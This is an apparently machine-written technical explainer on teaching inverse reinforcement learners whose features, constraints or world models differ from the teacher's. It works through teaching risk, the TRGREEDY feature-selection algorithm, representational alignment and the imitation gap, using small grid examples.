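# Teaching reward learners whose features, constraints or world model differ from the teacher's

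## What a teacher assumes about a learner that infers rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A learner watches someone perform a task, infers a reward that would explain the behaviour, and then acts on that reward, possibly in situations it never saw. The approach is attractive because people often cannot write down what they want, and demonstrating it is easier. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a competent driver, who trades off speed, distance to other cars, distance to the kerb and other factors but could not state the weight of each.

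Most work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies how a learner should infer a reward from demonstrations. The teacher knows the true reward and has to decide what to demonstrate. Either can be a person or a machine. Teaching an idealized learner is nearly trivial, since the teacher only has to behave optimally often enough. Teaching becomes hard when the learner sees different things from the teacher, can't freely copy the teacher, or has different beliefs about what actions do. Nearly all the evidence on these harder cases comes from theorems and from simulations on small grids.

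### Rewards, policies and feature expectations

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next (the dynamics), a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for each state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less.

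This example adds some numbers to a six-cell grid from Brown and Niekum (2018), *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The grid has two rows of three cells. The agent starts at the top right, and the task ends when it reaches the goal at the top left. The cell between them is grey, and the start and the whole bottom row are white. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and moves never fail. Each step on a white cell gives a reward of −0.2, each step on the grey cell gives −0.8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

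A feature is a measurable property of a state. This grid has two, whiteness and greyness, so the feature vector φ(s) is (1, 0) on a white cell, (0, 1) on the grey cell and (0, 0) at the goal. The reward is linear in the features:

R(s) = w*·φ(s), with true weights w* = (−0.2, −0.8).

Linearity restricts less than it seems to, because a feature can itself be any nonlinear function of the state. It also has a very convenient consequence. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it collects on average,

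μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The return of π is then simply w*·μ(π). Two numbers per policy settle everything that matters in the grid:

| Route from the start | White total | Grey total | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the grey cell | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.92 |
| Detour along the whole bottom row | 3.44 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Down, left, then up through the grey cell | 2.71 | 0.73 | −1.13 |

The detour is optimal.

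### A learner that matches features

A learner that watches the detour cannot tell what the weights are. Any pair of negative weights produces the same route if the penalty for grey is more than about 2.7 times the penalty for white. A reward of zero everywhere is also consistent with the detour, because it makes every route optimal.

Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by having the learner match the feature expectations of the demonstrations instead of recovering the reward. The learner starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance ε. It can then choose one of the collected policies at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its feature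 expectations within ε of the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows no faster than k/((1−γ)²ε²), up to a logarithmic factor, where k is the number of features. The final weights may be very different from w*, but this does no harm because policies with equal feature expectations have equal returns under any weights.

Matching leaves a second ambiguity, since several policies can share the same totals. Add a third row to the grid, a white one above the start, so that a second detour of equal length runs over the top. A teacher who always goes round the bottom has the same feature expectations as a learner who always goes round the top. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, supplied the tie-breaking rule that much later work adopted: among the policies that match, take the most random one. In its discounted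 form the rule maximizes the causal entropy

H(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[−log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

subject to μ(π) equalling the demonstrated totals. On the enlarged grid, a policy that always takes the same detour has entropy 0, and one that tosses a fair coin at the start has entropy log 2, or about 0.69. The learner therefore tosses the coin. The reasoning is that the demonstrations gave it no grounds for preferring either side.

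Causal entropy differs from the ordinary entropy of a trajectory when moves can fail. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the ordinary entropy into a part from the agent's choices and a part from chance in the environment. A learner that maximized the sum would have a reason to seek out places where its moves have unpredictable results. Causal entropy includes only the part from the choices, each conditioned on what the agent knows when it makes that choice.

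The learner keeps a provisional weight for each feature and plans with those weights. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of the action's value, so better actions are more likely but the best one isn't certain. If its policy collects more of a feature than the demonstrations did, it lowers that feature's weight, and if it collects less, it raises the weight, until the totals match. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies this rule to games with so many players that each one responds only to the behaviour of the crowd.

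### The guarantee for the idealized learner

Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Learner-aware Teaching*, state what a teacher can count on when nothing goes wrong. Write μ̂ for the average feature totals in the demonstrations, π* for the optimal policy and π_L for the policy that the learner ends up with. Two conditions have to hold. The demonstrations represent optimal behaviour well, so that ‖μ̂ − μ(π*)‖ ≤ ε, and the learner matches them well, so that ‖μ(π_L) − μ̂‖ ≤ ε, with distances measured in the ordinary Euclidean way. By the triangle inequality the learner's totals lie within 2ε of the optimal ones. The loss in return is then

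w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π_L)) ≤ ‖w*‖ · ‖μ(π*) − μ(π_L)‖ ≤ 2ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second uses the convention that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which implies that the Euclidean length of w* is also at most 1.

This worst-case bound is often loose. On the six-cell grid with ε = 0.1, a learner that usually takes the detour can cut straight across about one time in thirteen before its totals differ from the teacher's by 0.2. It then loses about 0.02 in reward on average, a tenth of what the bound allows. The bound on the number of demonstrations is even looser. For this grid, at an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 175,000 trajectories as a sufficient number, but one is enough because nothing in the grid is random.

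A teacher can exploit that gap by choosing demonstrations carefully. If the teacher takes action a in state s and a is optimal, the true weights must satisfy w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0 for every alternative b, where μ(s,a) denotes the feature totals from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Some demonstrations yield stronger inequalities than others. On the grid, a demonstration that starts in the middle of the bottom row shows only that grey is no better than white, while one that starts at the top right shows that grey is bad enough to justify a long detour.

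Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, choose at each step the demonstration that most reduces the volume of reward weights consistent with the demonstrations so far. Brown and Niekum look for the smallest set of demonstrations that leaves only those rewards under which the teacher's policy is optimal. In Cakmak and Lopes's simulations, a learner that saw demonstrations from random starting points needed many more of them to do about as well as one taught by their method, on average 16 times as many in two of the four navigation tasks and 8 times as many in the other two. Brown and Niekum found, on 20 random grids with eight features, that the volume method tends to stop too early. It produced 8 state-action pairs where their own method produced 17, and the learner's average loss was 0.56 with the volume method and 0.001 with theirs.

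Both algorithms assume that the teacher knows the learner fully, as Tschiatschek and colleagues point out. The teacher computes μ(s,a) and μ(s,b) in the inequality from its own features and dynamics, and a learner that computes them differently will draw a different conclusion from the same demonstration. This mismatch is arguably a bigger problem for an efficient teacher than for one that gives redundant demonstrations, because the efficient teacher provides only the evidence that one particular learner needs.

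### Three ways in which the learner can differ

The 2ε guarantee rests on three assumptions about the learner, and each can fail in quite ordinary circumstances.

*The learner sees the same features.* *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) describes a person teaching a self-driving car. The person responds to what a scene means, but the car gets much cruder information from its cameras and distance sensors. It may match the demonstrations perfectly in the features it has and still miss what the person cared about. A colour-blind learner on the six-cell grid registers only how long it takes to reach the goal. To this learner, the detour and the third route in the table are identical, with a total of 3.44 each, although the third route is the worst of the three. Abbeel and Ng show that if the reward expressible in the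 learner's features differs from the true reward by only a small amount in every state, the loss stays in proportion to that amount. The loss depends on how much of the reward the learner cannot register, which Haug and colleagues call the teaching risk.

*The teacher assumes that the learner is free to copy it.* Tschiatschek and colleagues imagine a robot that shows a vegetarian how to roast a chicken. The vegetarian understands the demonstration but will not follow it. No policy the vegetarian accepts comes within ε of the demonstrated totals, so the second condition of the guarantee fails however good the demonstrations are.

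The teacher assumes that the learner shares its beliefs about how actions work. Suppose a host sets the thermostat to 20 degrees and waits, knowing that the room warms at the same rate at any higher setting. A guest who believes that a higher setting heats the room faster concludes that the host does not mind an hour in the cold. The guest can observe every relevant feature and take the same actions as the host, but still infers the wrong reward. Feature expectations depend on the dynamics as well as the policy, so a learner with a different model of the dynamics can also find a policy that matches the teacher's feature expectations under that model but not in the real environment.

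The three categories overlap. Tschiatschek and colleagues count both mismatched worldviews and physical limits as "preferences" of their learner, and a trainee surgeon with unsteady hands could be described as either constrained or having different dynamics. The division is still useful because the remedies differ. For example, it is sometimes possible to add a missing sensor, but a vegetarian learner needs a different recipe.

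### Who is teaching whom

Cakmak and Lopes had two applications in mind, and the assumptions fail differently in each. In the first, a machine teaches a person, as in flight or surgical training. The machine can compute optimal behaviour and search through thousands of candidate demonstrations, but its model of how the person infers rewards is a guess, because no one designed the person's method and feature matching is at best a hypothesis about how people learn.

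In the second, a person teaches a machine, such as a household robot. An engineer can inspect and change the learner's algorithm and sensors, so the doubt is about the teacher instead. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked 60 people to move to one of three goals on a grid, some just to reach it and others to show a partner which goal held the reward. Those who were showing took the more revealing approach in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, against 1.05 for the rest. On a second grid with coloured tiles, people who were showing looped back and forth between safe tiles to show that they were safe. A standard IRL algorithm learned the reward better from such demonstrations. But the demonstrations are not samples of optimal behaviour, so they break the first condition of the guarantee, and a learner that matched feature totals would presumably copy the loops too.

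In both directions, the teacher can be learner-agnostic or learner-aware. A *learner-agnostic* teacher ignores how the learner differs from it and usually demonstrates the optimal policy. A *learner-aware* teacher chooses demonstrations based on how this particular learner will learn from them.

The six-cell grid shows how much the two teachers' results can differ. Suppose the learner refuses to enter the bottom-left cell, so that every route it accepts to the goal crosses the grey one. The agnostic teacher demonstrates the detour. The learner cannot reproduce it, so it gets as close as it can to the demonstrated totals, reaching about 3.50 white and 0.65 grey by wandering on white cells before it crosses the grey one. Its return is −1.22. The aware teacher walks straight across the grey cell, which is a mistake by the teacher's own standards. The learner copies this route and gets −0.92,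 the best return it can get. To choose this route, the teacher had to know about the forbidden cell in advance, so it needed a learner model, a description of how the learner sees, infers and acts.

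## When the learner lacks features that the reward depends on

A learner model must at least cover what the learner can observe. Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of five cells. An agent starts in a random cell and moves one cell left or right at every step, and it cannot stand still or leave the corridor. The cells give rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and the figures below use a discount factor of 0.9. Each cell is a separate feature, so a policy's feature expectations are its discounted visits to each cell.

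The optimal policy goes to the right-hand end and then alternates between cells 4 and 5, with an average return of 6.20. Suppose the learner registers only the middle cell. It then gets a single number from the demonstration, 0.54 discounted visits to the middle. A policy that goes to the left-hand end and alternates between cells 1 and 2 also makes 0.54 discounted visits, but its return is −6.20, the lowest possible in this corridor. The learner cannot distinguish between these two policies, which are the only deterministic ones that match the demonstration.

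A teacher who knows this may do better by giving a demonstration with a lower return. Haug and colleagues propose going to the middle cell and then alternating between cells 3 and 4. This has a return of only 2.09, but its mirror image has a return of −2.09, so a learner that wrongly picks the mirror image loses much less than it would after the higher-return demonstration. A safer demonstration, which they do not discuss, is to stay out of the middle cell, or to move right out of it when starting there.

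| Demonstration | Visits to the middle cell | Return | Return of its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go right, then alternate between 4 and 5 | 0.54 | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Go to the middle, then alternate between 3 and 4 | 4.65 | 2.09 | −2.09 |
| Stay out of the middle | 0.20 | 1.33 | −1.33 |

No demonstration has a better worst case than the one in the last row, but only the worst case improves. A learner that picks one of the twins at random averages zero whichever row the teacher chooses. A learner that takes the most random matching policy gets exactly zero every time. That policy must be its own mirror image, because it is unique and the mirror image of any matching policy also matches and is just as random. So the teacher's choice of demonstration can limit how badly this learner does, but it can't teach the learner to prefer right to left.

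### The worldview matrix and the teaching risk

Haug and colleagues use a worldview matrix A to describe what the learner observes. Where the teacher observes the feature vector φ(s), the learner observes Aφ(s). For the corridor learner, A is the single row (0 0 1 0 0). A row can also combine features. The colour-blind learner on the six-cell grid cannot tell white cells from grey ones, so its matrix is (1 1).

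Because A is linear, the learner's view of a policy's feature expectations is Aμ(π). Write d for the difference μ(π_T) − μ(π_L) between the teacher's policy and the learner's. The two policies look identical to the learner exactly when Ad = 0, which means that d lies in the kernel of A, the set of vectors that A sends to zero. Whether this matters depends on how much the true reward varies along the kernel. The teaching risk measures that:

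ρ(A; w*) = max w*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The true weights w* here have Euclidean length 1. They are the sum of a hidden part h, which lies in the kernel, and a visible part p, which is perpendicular to the kernel. For any v in the kernel, w*·v therefore equals h·v. The maximum occurs when v points in the direction of h, so the teaching risk is the length of h. It is 0 if the learner can express the whole reward in its own features and 1 if it can express none of it.

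The corridor learner has a risk of 1, because the one cell it registers has no weight in the reward. The colour-blind learner has a lower risk. Its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1), which represent swapping grey cells for white ones. Scaled to length 1, the weights (−0.2, −0.8) become (−0.24, −0.97). The part of this vector along the kernel has length 0.51, which is the learner's risk.

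### How much hidden features can cost

If the learner matches the demonstrations perfectly in its own view, d lies in the kernel and the definition of the risk gives

|w*·d| ≤ ρ(A; w*) · ‖d‖.

The bound is exact for the colour-blind learner. The feature expectations of the detour and the longer route through the grey cell are 1.03 apart, so the bound is 0.51 × 1.03 = 0.53. Undoing the scaling of the weights gives 0.44, which equals the difference between the two returns of −0.69 and −1.13. The bound is always exact when the kernel is one-dimensional, because d must then lie along that single dimension.

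Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues extends this to a learner that matches only approximately. It uses two further quantities. The diameter, diam μ(Π), is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The other is σ(A), the smallest factor by which A stretches or shrinks a vector that is perpendicular to its kernel. If ‖Ad‖ < ε, then

|w*·d| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

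The proof splits d in the same way as w*, into a visible part d_p and a hidden part d_h. By the triangle inequality, |w*·d| is at most |w*·d_p| + |w*·d_h|, and each term is bounded separately.

- The matrix removes the hidden part, so Ad = Ad_p. Since A shrinks d_p by a factor of σ(A) at worst, ‖d_p‖ ≤ ‖Ad‖/σ(A) < ε/σ(A). The weights have length 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w*·d_p| is less than ε/σ(A) too.
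- By the definition of the risk, |w*·d_h| is at most ρ(A; w*) · ‖d_h‖. The hidden part cannot be longer than d itself, and d cannot be longer than the diameter.

The ε/σ(A) term comes from imperfect matching, and the learner can reduce it with more demonstrations and more training. The teaching-risk term does not shrink however well the learner matches. The corridor has a diameter of 8.30, so with a risk of 1 and perfect matching, the bound on the loss is 13.1 in the original units. The learner that finishes at the wrong end loses 12.4. The bound is nearly tight here, but the corridor's symmetry makes it an unusually bad case.

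### Why an optimal demonstration can look like a mistake

A learner that looks for a reward to explain the demonstration, instead of just matching visits, has a different problem. In the corridor, the best policy visits the middle cell 4.65 times if the learner assumes the cell is good and 0.20 times if it assumes the cell is bad. The teacher visits it 0.54 times, which fits neither assumption. Only the uninformative reward of zero everywhere makes the demonstration optimal.

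Haug and colleagues generalize this in their Proposition 1. If the teaching risk is positive, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero reward that the learner can express. The proof assumes that the feature expectations of all policies fill a solid body with a smooth surface. The optimal policy lies on the surface, at a point where w* is perpendicular to it. Because the risk is positive, some direction in the kernel is not tangent to the surface there, so a step in that direction leads inside the body. The learner cannot distinguish the inside point from the optimal one. The body extends in every direction around an inside point, so under any nonzero reward the learner can express, some policy does better than both.

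The smoothness assumption fails in any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, because the body is then a polytope, which has flat faces and corners. At a corner, many reward vectors have the same optimal policy, and the learner needs to be able to express only one of them. Suppose, for example, that the corridor learner also registers cell 5. The risk is still 0.77, but the optimal policy visits cell 5 more often than any other policy does, so it is optimal under a reward for visiting cell 5, which this learner can express. The proposition therefore fails on the kind of grid that the paper uses for its experiments.

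Theorem 2 does not have this problem, since its proof needs no smooth surface. It gives a limit on how bad an optimal policy has to look. For some unit-length weight vector in the learner's own features, the optimal policy falls short of the best one by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1 − ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The natural candidate for these weights is the visible part p of the true reward. Since π* is optimal, no other policy gains on it under p + h together. Under h alone, no policy loses to π* by more than ρ · diam μ(Π), so under p alone no policy can beat it by more than that amount. The remaining factors come from rescaling the learner's weights to length 1. As the risk approaches 0 the shortfall disappears, and as the risk approaches 1 the limit grows without bound.

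In practice, a learner could treat a small shortfall as noise and still infer something close to p. If the shortfall is large, the learner could just as well conclude that the teacher is incompetent.

### Teaching features instead of more demonstrations

Since demonstrations alone cannot lower the risk, Haug and colleagues let the teacher change the learner's worldview. Teaching a feature f adds it to A as a new row, so the learner also observes f·φ(s) in every state. This could mean installing a sensor on a car or robot, or pointing out to a person a quantity they had not taken into account.

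If f were unrestricted, the teacher would choose f = w*, which brings the risk to zero in one step. But this would tell the learner the reward of every state, and a teacher who can do that has little need of demonstrations. Haug and colleagues therefore give the teacher a fixed, finite list of teachable features. If the learner is a machine, the list depends on which sensors exist and what they cost, while for a person each feature must be a simple combination of things that people can observe.

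Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, works in rounds:

1. For each feature on the list, the teacher computes what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it.
2. The teacher teaches the feature that gives the lowest risk.
3. The learner trains a policy to match the teacher's feature expectations as they look in its enlarged worldview.

Suppose the teachable features in the corridor are the single cells. Cells 5 and 1 have the largest weights and lower the risk equally, so the teacher can start with either one. The table starts with cell 5 and assumes that the teacher demonstrates the optimal policy and the learner matches it perfectly.

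| Cells the learner registers | Teaching risk | Loss that the bound allows | Largest actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| 3, 5 | 0.77 | 10.2 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 1 | 0.45 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4 | 0.32 | 4.1 | 0 |
| 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the list also contains the combined feature "cell 5 minus cell 1", TRGREEDY chooses it first and immediately reaches 0.45, because this feature captures the two largest weights with their opposite signs. How much the teacher can achieve in a given number of rounds therefore depends heavily on who drew up the list and how.

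The last column of the table shows a limitation of the teaching risk. This learner needed only one additional cell to find the optimal policy, and any cell except the middle one would have worked, even cell 2 or 4, because the learner only had to distinguish left from right. The risk depends only on how much of the reward is hidden, so it doesn't account for what visible features can reveal about where the agent must be going. A teacher who kept adding sensors until the risk was small would have added three unnecessary ones.

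Greedy selection can also miss the best set of features. Suppose the reward depends on a single feature x, and the list contains x + z, x + 3y and x − 3y. TRGREEDY starts with x + z because it lowers the risk from 1 to 0.71, while each of the others lowers it only to 0.95. After its second choice, the risk is still 0.69. Choosing x + 3y and x − 3y would have lowered the risk to zero, because the learner could add the two and recover x.

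A more practical concern is that TRGREEDY reduces only one of the two terms in Theorem 1, the teaching risk. Suppose the corridor learner registers cells 3 and 5, and the teacher adds a sensor that responds to cell 5 and, a hundred times more weakly, to cell 4. The risk falls from 0.77 to 0.71, just as it would if the learner could observe cell 4 clearly, because the teaching risk doesn't depend on how faint a signal is. But σ(A) falls from 1 to about 0.007, so the loss from imperfect matching could rise from ε to 141ε. Real sensors are noisy, so it would make sense to look at σ(A) as well.

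### What the experiments on grids found

Haug and colleagues tested this only in simulation. Most of their experiments used grids of 20 × 20 cells, grouped into blocks of 2 × 2. Each of the 100 blocks was a feature, and the reward weights were random. The learner used a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm.

In one experiment, Haug and colleagues gave learners random worldview matrices with 1 to 100 rows, using five matrices for each number of rows, and had each learner match an optimal policy. When the risk was high, some learners did well and others badly, and the spread narrowed as the risk fell. We would expect this if the risk measures how badly a learner can do rather than how badly it usually does. Many learners did well at quite high risks, and the researchers conclude that the bound in Theorem 1 is too conservative in general.

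The bound appears conservative in a rough calculation. If all 100 weights are equally large, each is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10, so every return lies between −1 and 1. Two policies that settle in different blocks three steps from a common start have feature expectations about 10 apart. The bound then exceeds the whole range of possible returns, and so excludes nothing, until the risk drops below about 0.2. Random features lower the risk slowly. A learner with ℓ random directions out of 100 has a squared risk of 1 − ℓ/100 on average, so it would need about 96 of them to reach that level.

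Learners with a high teaching risk also did better when the discount factor γ was larger, that is, when later rewards counted for more. Haug and colleagues attribute this to how much a learner has to recognize. A patient learner only has to know of one rewarding place, which may be far away, whereas an impatient one has to recognize the rewarding places nearby, which is harder with a poor worldview.

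They then compared TRGREEDY with two other ways of choosing the next feature in 100 runs, each with a new grid and a new list of 70 random teachable features. The discount factor was 0.9. RANDOM picks any feature from the list. PERFGREEDY simulates a full round of learning for every remaining feature and picks the one that gives the simulated learner the best performance. TRGREEDY consistently did better than RANDOM and slightly worse than PERFGREEDY.

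PERFGREEDY has a small advantage, but it takes far longer to run and requires the teacher to know which learning algorithm the learner uses. Simulating the wrong algorithm can be badly misleading, because two learners can both match the demonstrations perfectly and still end up at opposite ends of a corridor. TRGREEDY requires only the kernel of A and the true reward, so it seems the better choice for a teacher who is unsure how the learner learns.

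On a smaller grid with a few very good blocks and a few obstacles, TRGREEDY usually began with one of the good blocks. This makes sense because those features have the largest weights.

### When the teacher is wrong about what the learner sees

TRGREEDY assumes that the teacher knows the worldview matrix, or at least its kernel, and a teacher of people can only guess at it.

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, studied such errors in a simpler problem, where a teacher picks labelled examples so that a learner can sort items into two classes. In one setting, the teacher is mistaken about the learner's features, but each item lies within a distance δ of where the teacher thinks it is. They bound the learner's error when the problem is smooth, meaning that shifting a set of examples by δ changes at most λδ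 labels under any hypothesis. The bound grows exponentially in λδ, and at the learning rate of 0.5 used in their experiments, it doubles with each additional label that might change. In simulations with 160 images of moths and butterflies, teaching still worked well when they shifted the features at random.

This is mildly reassuring for a teacher whose model of the learner is slightly inaccurate. The reassurance does not extend to a missing feature, which is rarely a small shift. A colour-blind learner sees grey and white cells as identical, however far apart they are in the teacher's features. The teaching risk is also sensitive to small errors. The corridor learner's risk is 0.77 if it registers cell 5 with a strength of 0.001, and 1 if it does not register the cell at all.

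The model also assumes that the teacher's features are complete. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) examines the opposite case, in which the demonstrator lacks a concept that the observer has. The paper's mazes contain blocks with notches that an agent can walk through. A simulated demonstrator that has not noticed this treats every block as solid. It prefers a pink goal to a yellow one, but in two mazes out of three it can reach the pink goal only through a notch, so it goes to the yellow one.

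Standard IRL inferred, with confidence, that the demonstrator preferred yellow. A joint model that inferred both the reward and whether the demonstrator knew about notches got the preference right. When Rane and colleagues asked 100 people to judge the same routes, their answers were much closer to the joint model's than to standard IRL's. People apparently consider what a demonstrator may have overlooked, at least when asked about it directly, as they were here. An extra sensor would not help a learner in this position, because the teacher's view of the task is what is incomplete.

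### Features that nobody has written down

Listing teachable features requires someone who can specify each one as a combination of known quantities, which is often the hard part. A person who wants a robot to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop knows what they mean, but may not be able to write it as a function of the robot's joint angles.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let people teach a robot a missing feature by hand. The person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak. The feature should only decrease along this path, which they call a feature trace. The person doesn't have to assign any numbers, because the order of the positions provides the training data. A trace of ten positions yields 45 ordered pairs, and a neural network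 can learn a nonlinear feature from a few traces. The robot then learns the feature's weight in the reward from demonstrations or corrections.

Rewards learned with features taught this way usually generalized better than those from a deep IRL method that learned everything at once from the raw state. The results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. The method also assumes that each trace starts where the feature is highest, which is easy to arrange for distance to a laptop but harder for something like slowing down near objects. It only partly relaxes the assumption of linearity, since the feature can be any function of the state but the teacher still has to know that it is missing.

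Language models can also supply missing features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) alternate between having a language model propose a feature that the robot seems to lack and using IRL to find weights for the enlarged feature set. Nobody has to know the robot's worldview matrix in advance. The method relies on the language model's common sense instead of the teacher's knowledge, so, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, it works only where the model's output agrees with what the person wants. Their evaluation also used the true features to judge whether the robot had completed the task, which a robot lacking those features could not do for itself.

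Sometimes a learner needs to generalize or remove features as well as add them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a person corrects a robot in ordinary language, for example by telling it not to spill coffee on a laptop. A language model can then add a feature (distance to the laptop), generalize one (distance to any electronic device) or remove an irrelevant one (distance to a wooden bowl). As in the work of Haug and colleagues, the reward is linear in the features.

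FLEX's developers compared it in seven navigation scenarios with Peng and colleagues' method, which can only add features. A score of 1 means optimal behaviour and 0 the worst possible.

| Edits that the scenario requires | Adding only | FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Remove | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Add and remove | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.99 |

These results suggest that the teaching risk does not fully capture what makes a worldview good. Removing a row from A never shrinks the kernel, so it never lowers the risk, and by this measure an extra feature never hurts the learner. But the theorem assumes that the learner matches the demonstrations closely in every feature it has, and each extra feature makes this harder. With only a few demonstrations, a superfluous feature also gives the learner another false explanation for what it saw. If the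 wooden bowl is far from the teacher's path each time, the robot may learn to avoid bowls. A teacher of features should probably weigh these drawbacks against the reduction in risk, but TRGREEDY does not account for them.

The evidence from people is more limited. Twelve participants typed corrections for a simulated robot arm and rated FLEX above the adding-only method on task performance, understanding what they intended and avoiding side effects. The experimenters had told them which preference to convey, always a conventional one such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The developers expect FLEX to break down for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are presumably the ones people most need to teach.

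All these methods need something to prompt the search for a missing feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations. Wide variation may mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, or that they found it too hard to control while attending to everything else. To find out which, the robot names the feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. These questions led to more accurate rewards than random queries did, both in simulation and with a real robot arm.

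*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection to choose which behaviours the person should compare. Both methods start from a set of candidate features that the robot can already compute, so they would help a learner that has the right features but too little evidence about them. The corridor learner would not learn which way to go, however many times it asked about the middle cell.

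### Representational alignment

The worldview matrix describes a special case of representational alignment, which is the extent to which two agents represent the same things in similar ways, whether or not a linear map connects their features. *Aligning Robot and Human Representations* (2023) argues that robot designers should not expect this alignment to arise by itself, and that a robot without it may learn the wrong reward from a person's input.

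Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, measured how much alignment matters compared with the teacher's expertise. They arranged items on a grid and divided them into classes. The teacher saw all the labels and revealed one example per class, and the student had to label the rest. To reduce alignment, the experimenters shuffled the student's grid, so items close together for the teacher could be far apart for the student. To reduce expertise, they gave the teacher some wrong labels.

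In simulations, a student often learned more from an error-prone teacher with a similar representation than from an expert with a different one. The pattern largely held for 480 human students of machine teachers. A teacher with no errors and a representational alignment of 0.3 did about as well as one with 40% of the labels wrong and an alignment of 0.8. The researchers varied the error rate after the fact, so no participant was taught at each level. The pattern was weaker when the classes ran in columns, because many people did not label items by their nearest example. The study used a classification task with a single round of teaching, so it supports the general concern about mismatched features but does not directly show how large the loss would be for a reward learner.

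However, matching the teacher's features more closely can make a learner worse. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (2026) describes training four robot policies to align their internal features with those of DINOv2, an image model. The researchers scored each representation by how well situations that lie close together in it tend to call for similar movements. The two policies that scored below DINOv2 improved, and the two that scored above it got worse. These policies imitate behaviour and do not infer rewards, but the result is a reason not to treat the teacher's features as the standard. In the model of Haug and colleagues, they are the standard by definition, because the true reward is a function of them.

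Sucholutsky and colleagues also let the teacher adapt by simulating what each student would learn from different sets of examples and choosing the set with the best average result. With one student, this student-centred teacher does as well as one that shares the student's representation. As the class grows, accuracy falls quickly and then levels off, because the same examples have to serve students who represent the items differently. A teacher of features would not face quite the same conflict. The most useful feature may differ between learners, but an additional feature never raises any learner's teaching risk.

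## Demonstrating for a learner that sees less than the teacher

Sometimes the teacher cannot add a feature, because a robot has only the camera it came with or a person's eyesight is limited. The teacher can then change only the demonstrations. In the corridor, changing them could not help the learner tell right from left, because nothing the learner did would reveal the difference. In many other tasks, a learner can get the missing information with some effort, for example by turning round, and the teacher can demonstrate how.

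Suppose a reward of 1 lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The teacher can see which door it is. The learner cannot, but it can look before choosing, for a penalty of 0.1. A teacher that maximizes its own return opens the correct door at once and gets 1. The learner sees the same two closed doors every time, and the teacher opens each door in half of the demonstrations. A learner that copies these frequencies gets 0.5 on average.

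A teacher that looks first, although it doesn't need to, gets only 0.9. But the learner can copy this teacher exactly by looking, seeing where the reward is and opening that door, so it also gets 0.9. More demonstrations of the direct route would not have helped, because none of them would show the teacher looking first.

Nearly all research on this problem studies learners that copy actions rather than infer rewards. Much of it comes from robotics, where engineers often train a teacher with full information in a simulator, because that is faster, and then train a camera-based learner to imitate it.

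### Why the learner averages over what it cannot see

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a perfect imitator always averages in this way. If f(s) is what the learner observes in state s, its policy after seeing o is

π_L(o) = E[π_T(s) | f(s) = o],

which is the teacher's policy averaged over all the states that look like o. They call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the imitation gap.

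In one of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a row of cells, and the goal is at one end or the other. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. Suppose each end is 10 cells away and the learner sees only one cell in each direction. Its best policy is to walk towards one end and turn back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. A learner that imitates the teacher instead steps left or right at random until it can see one of the ends, and takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

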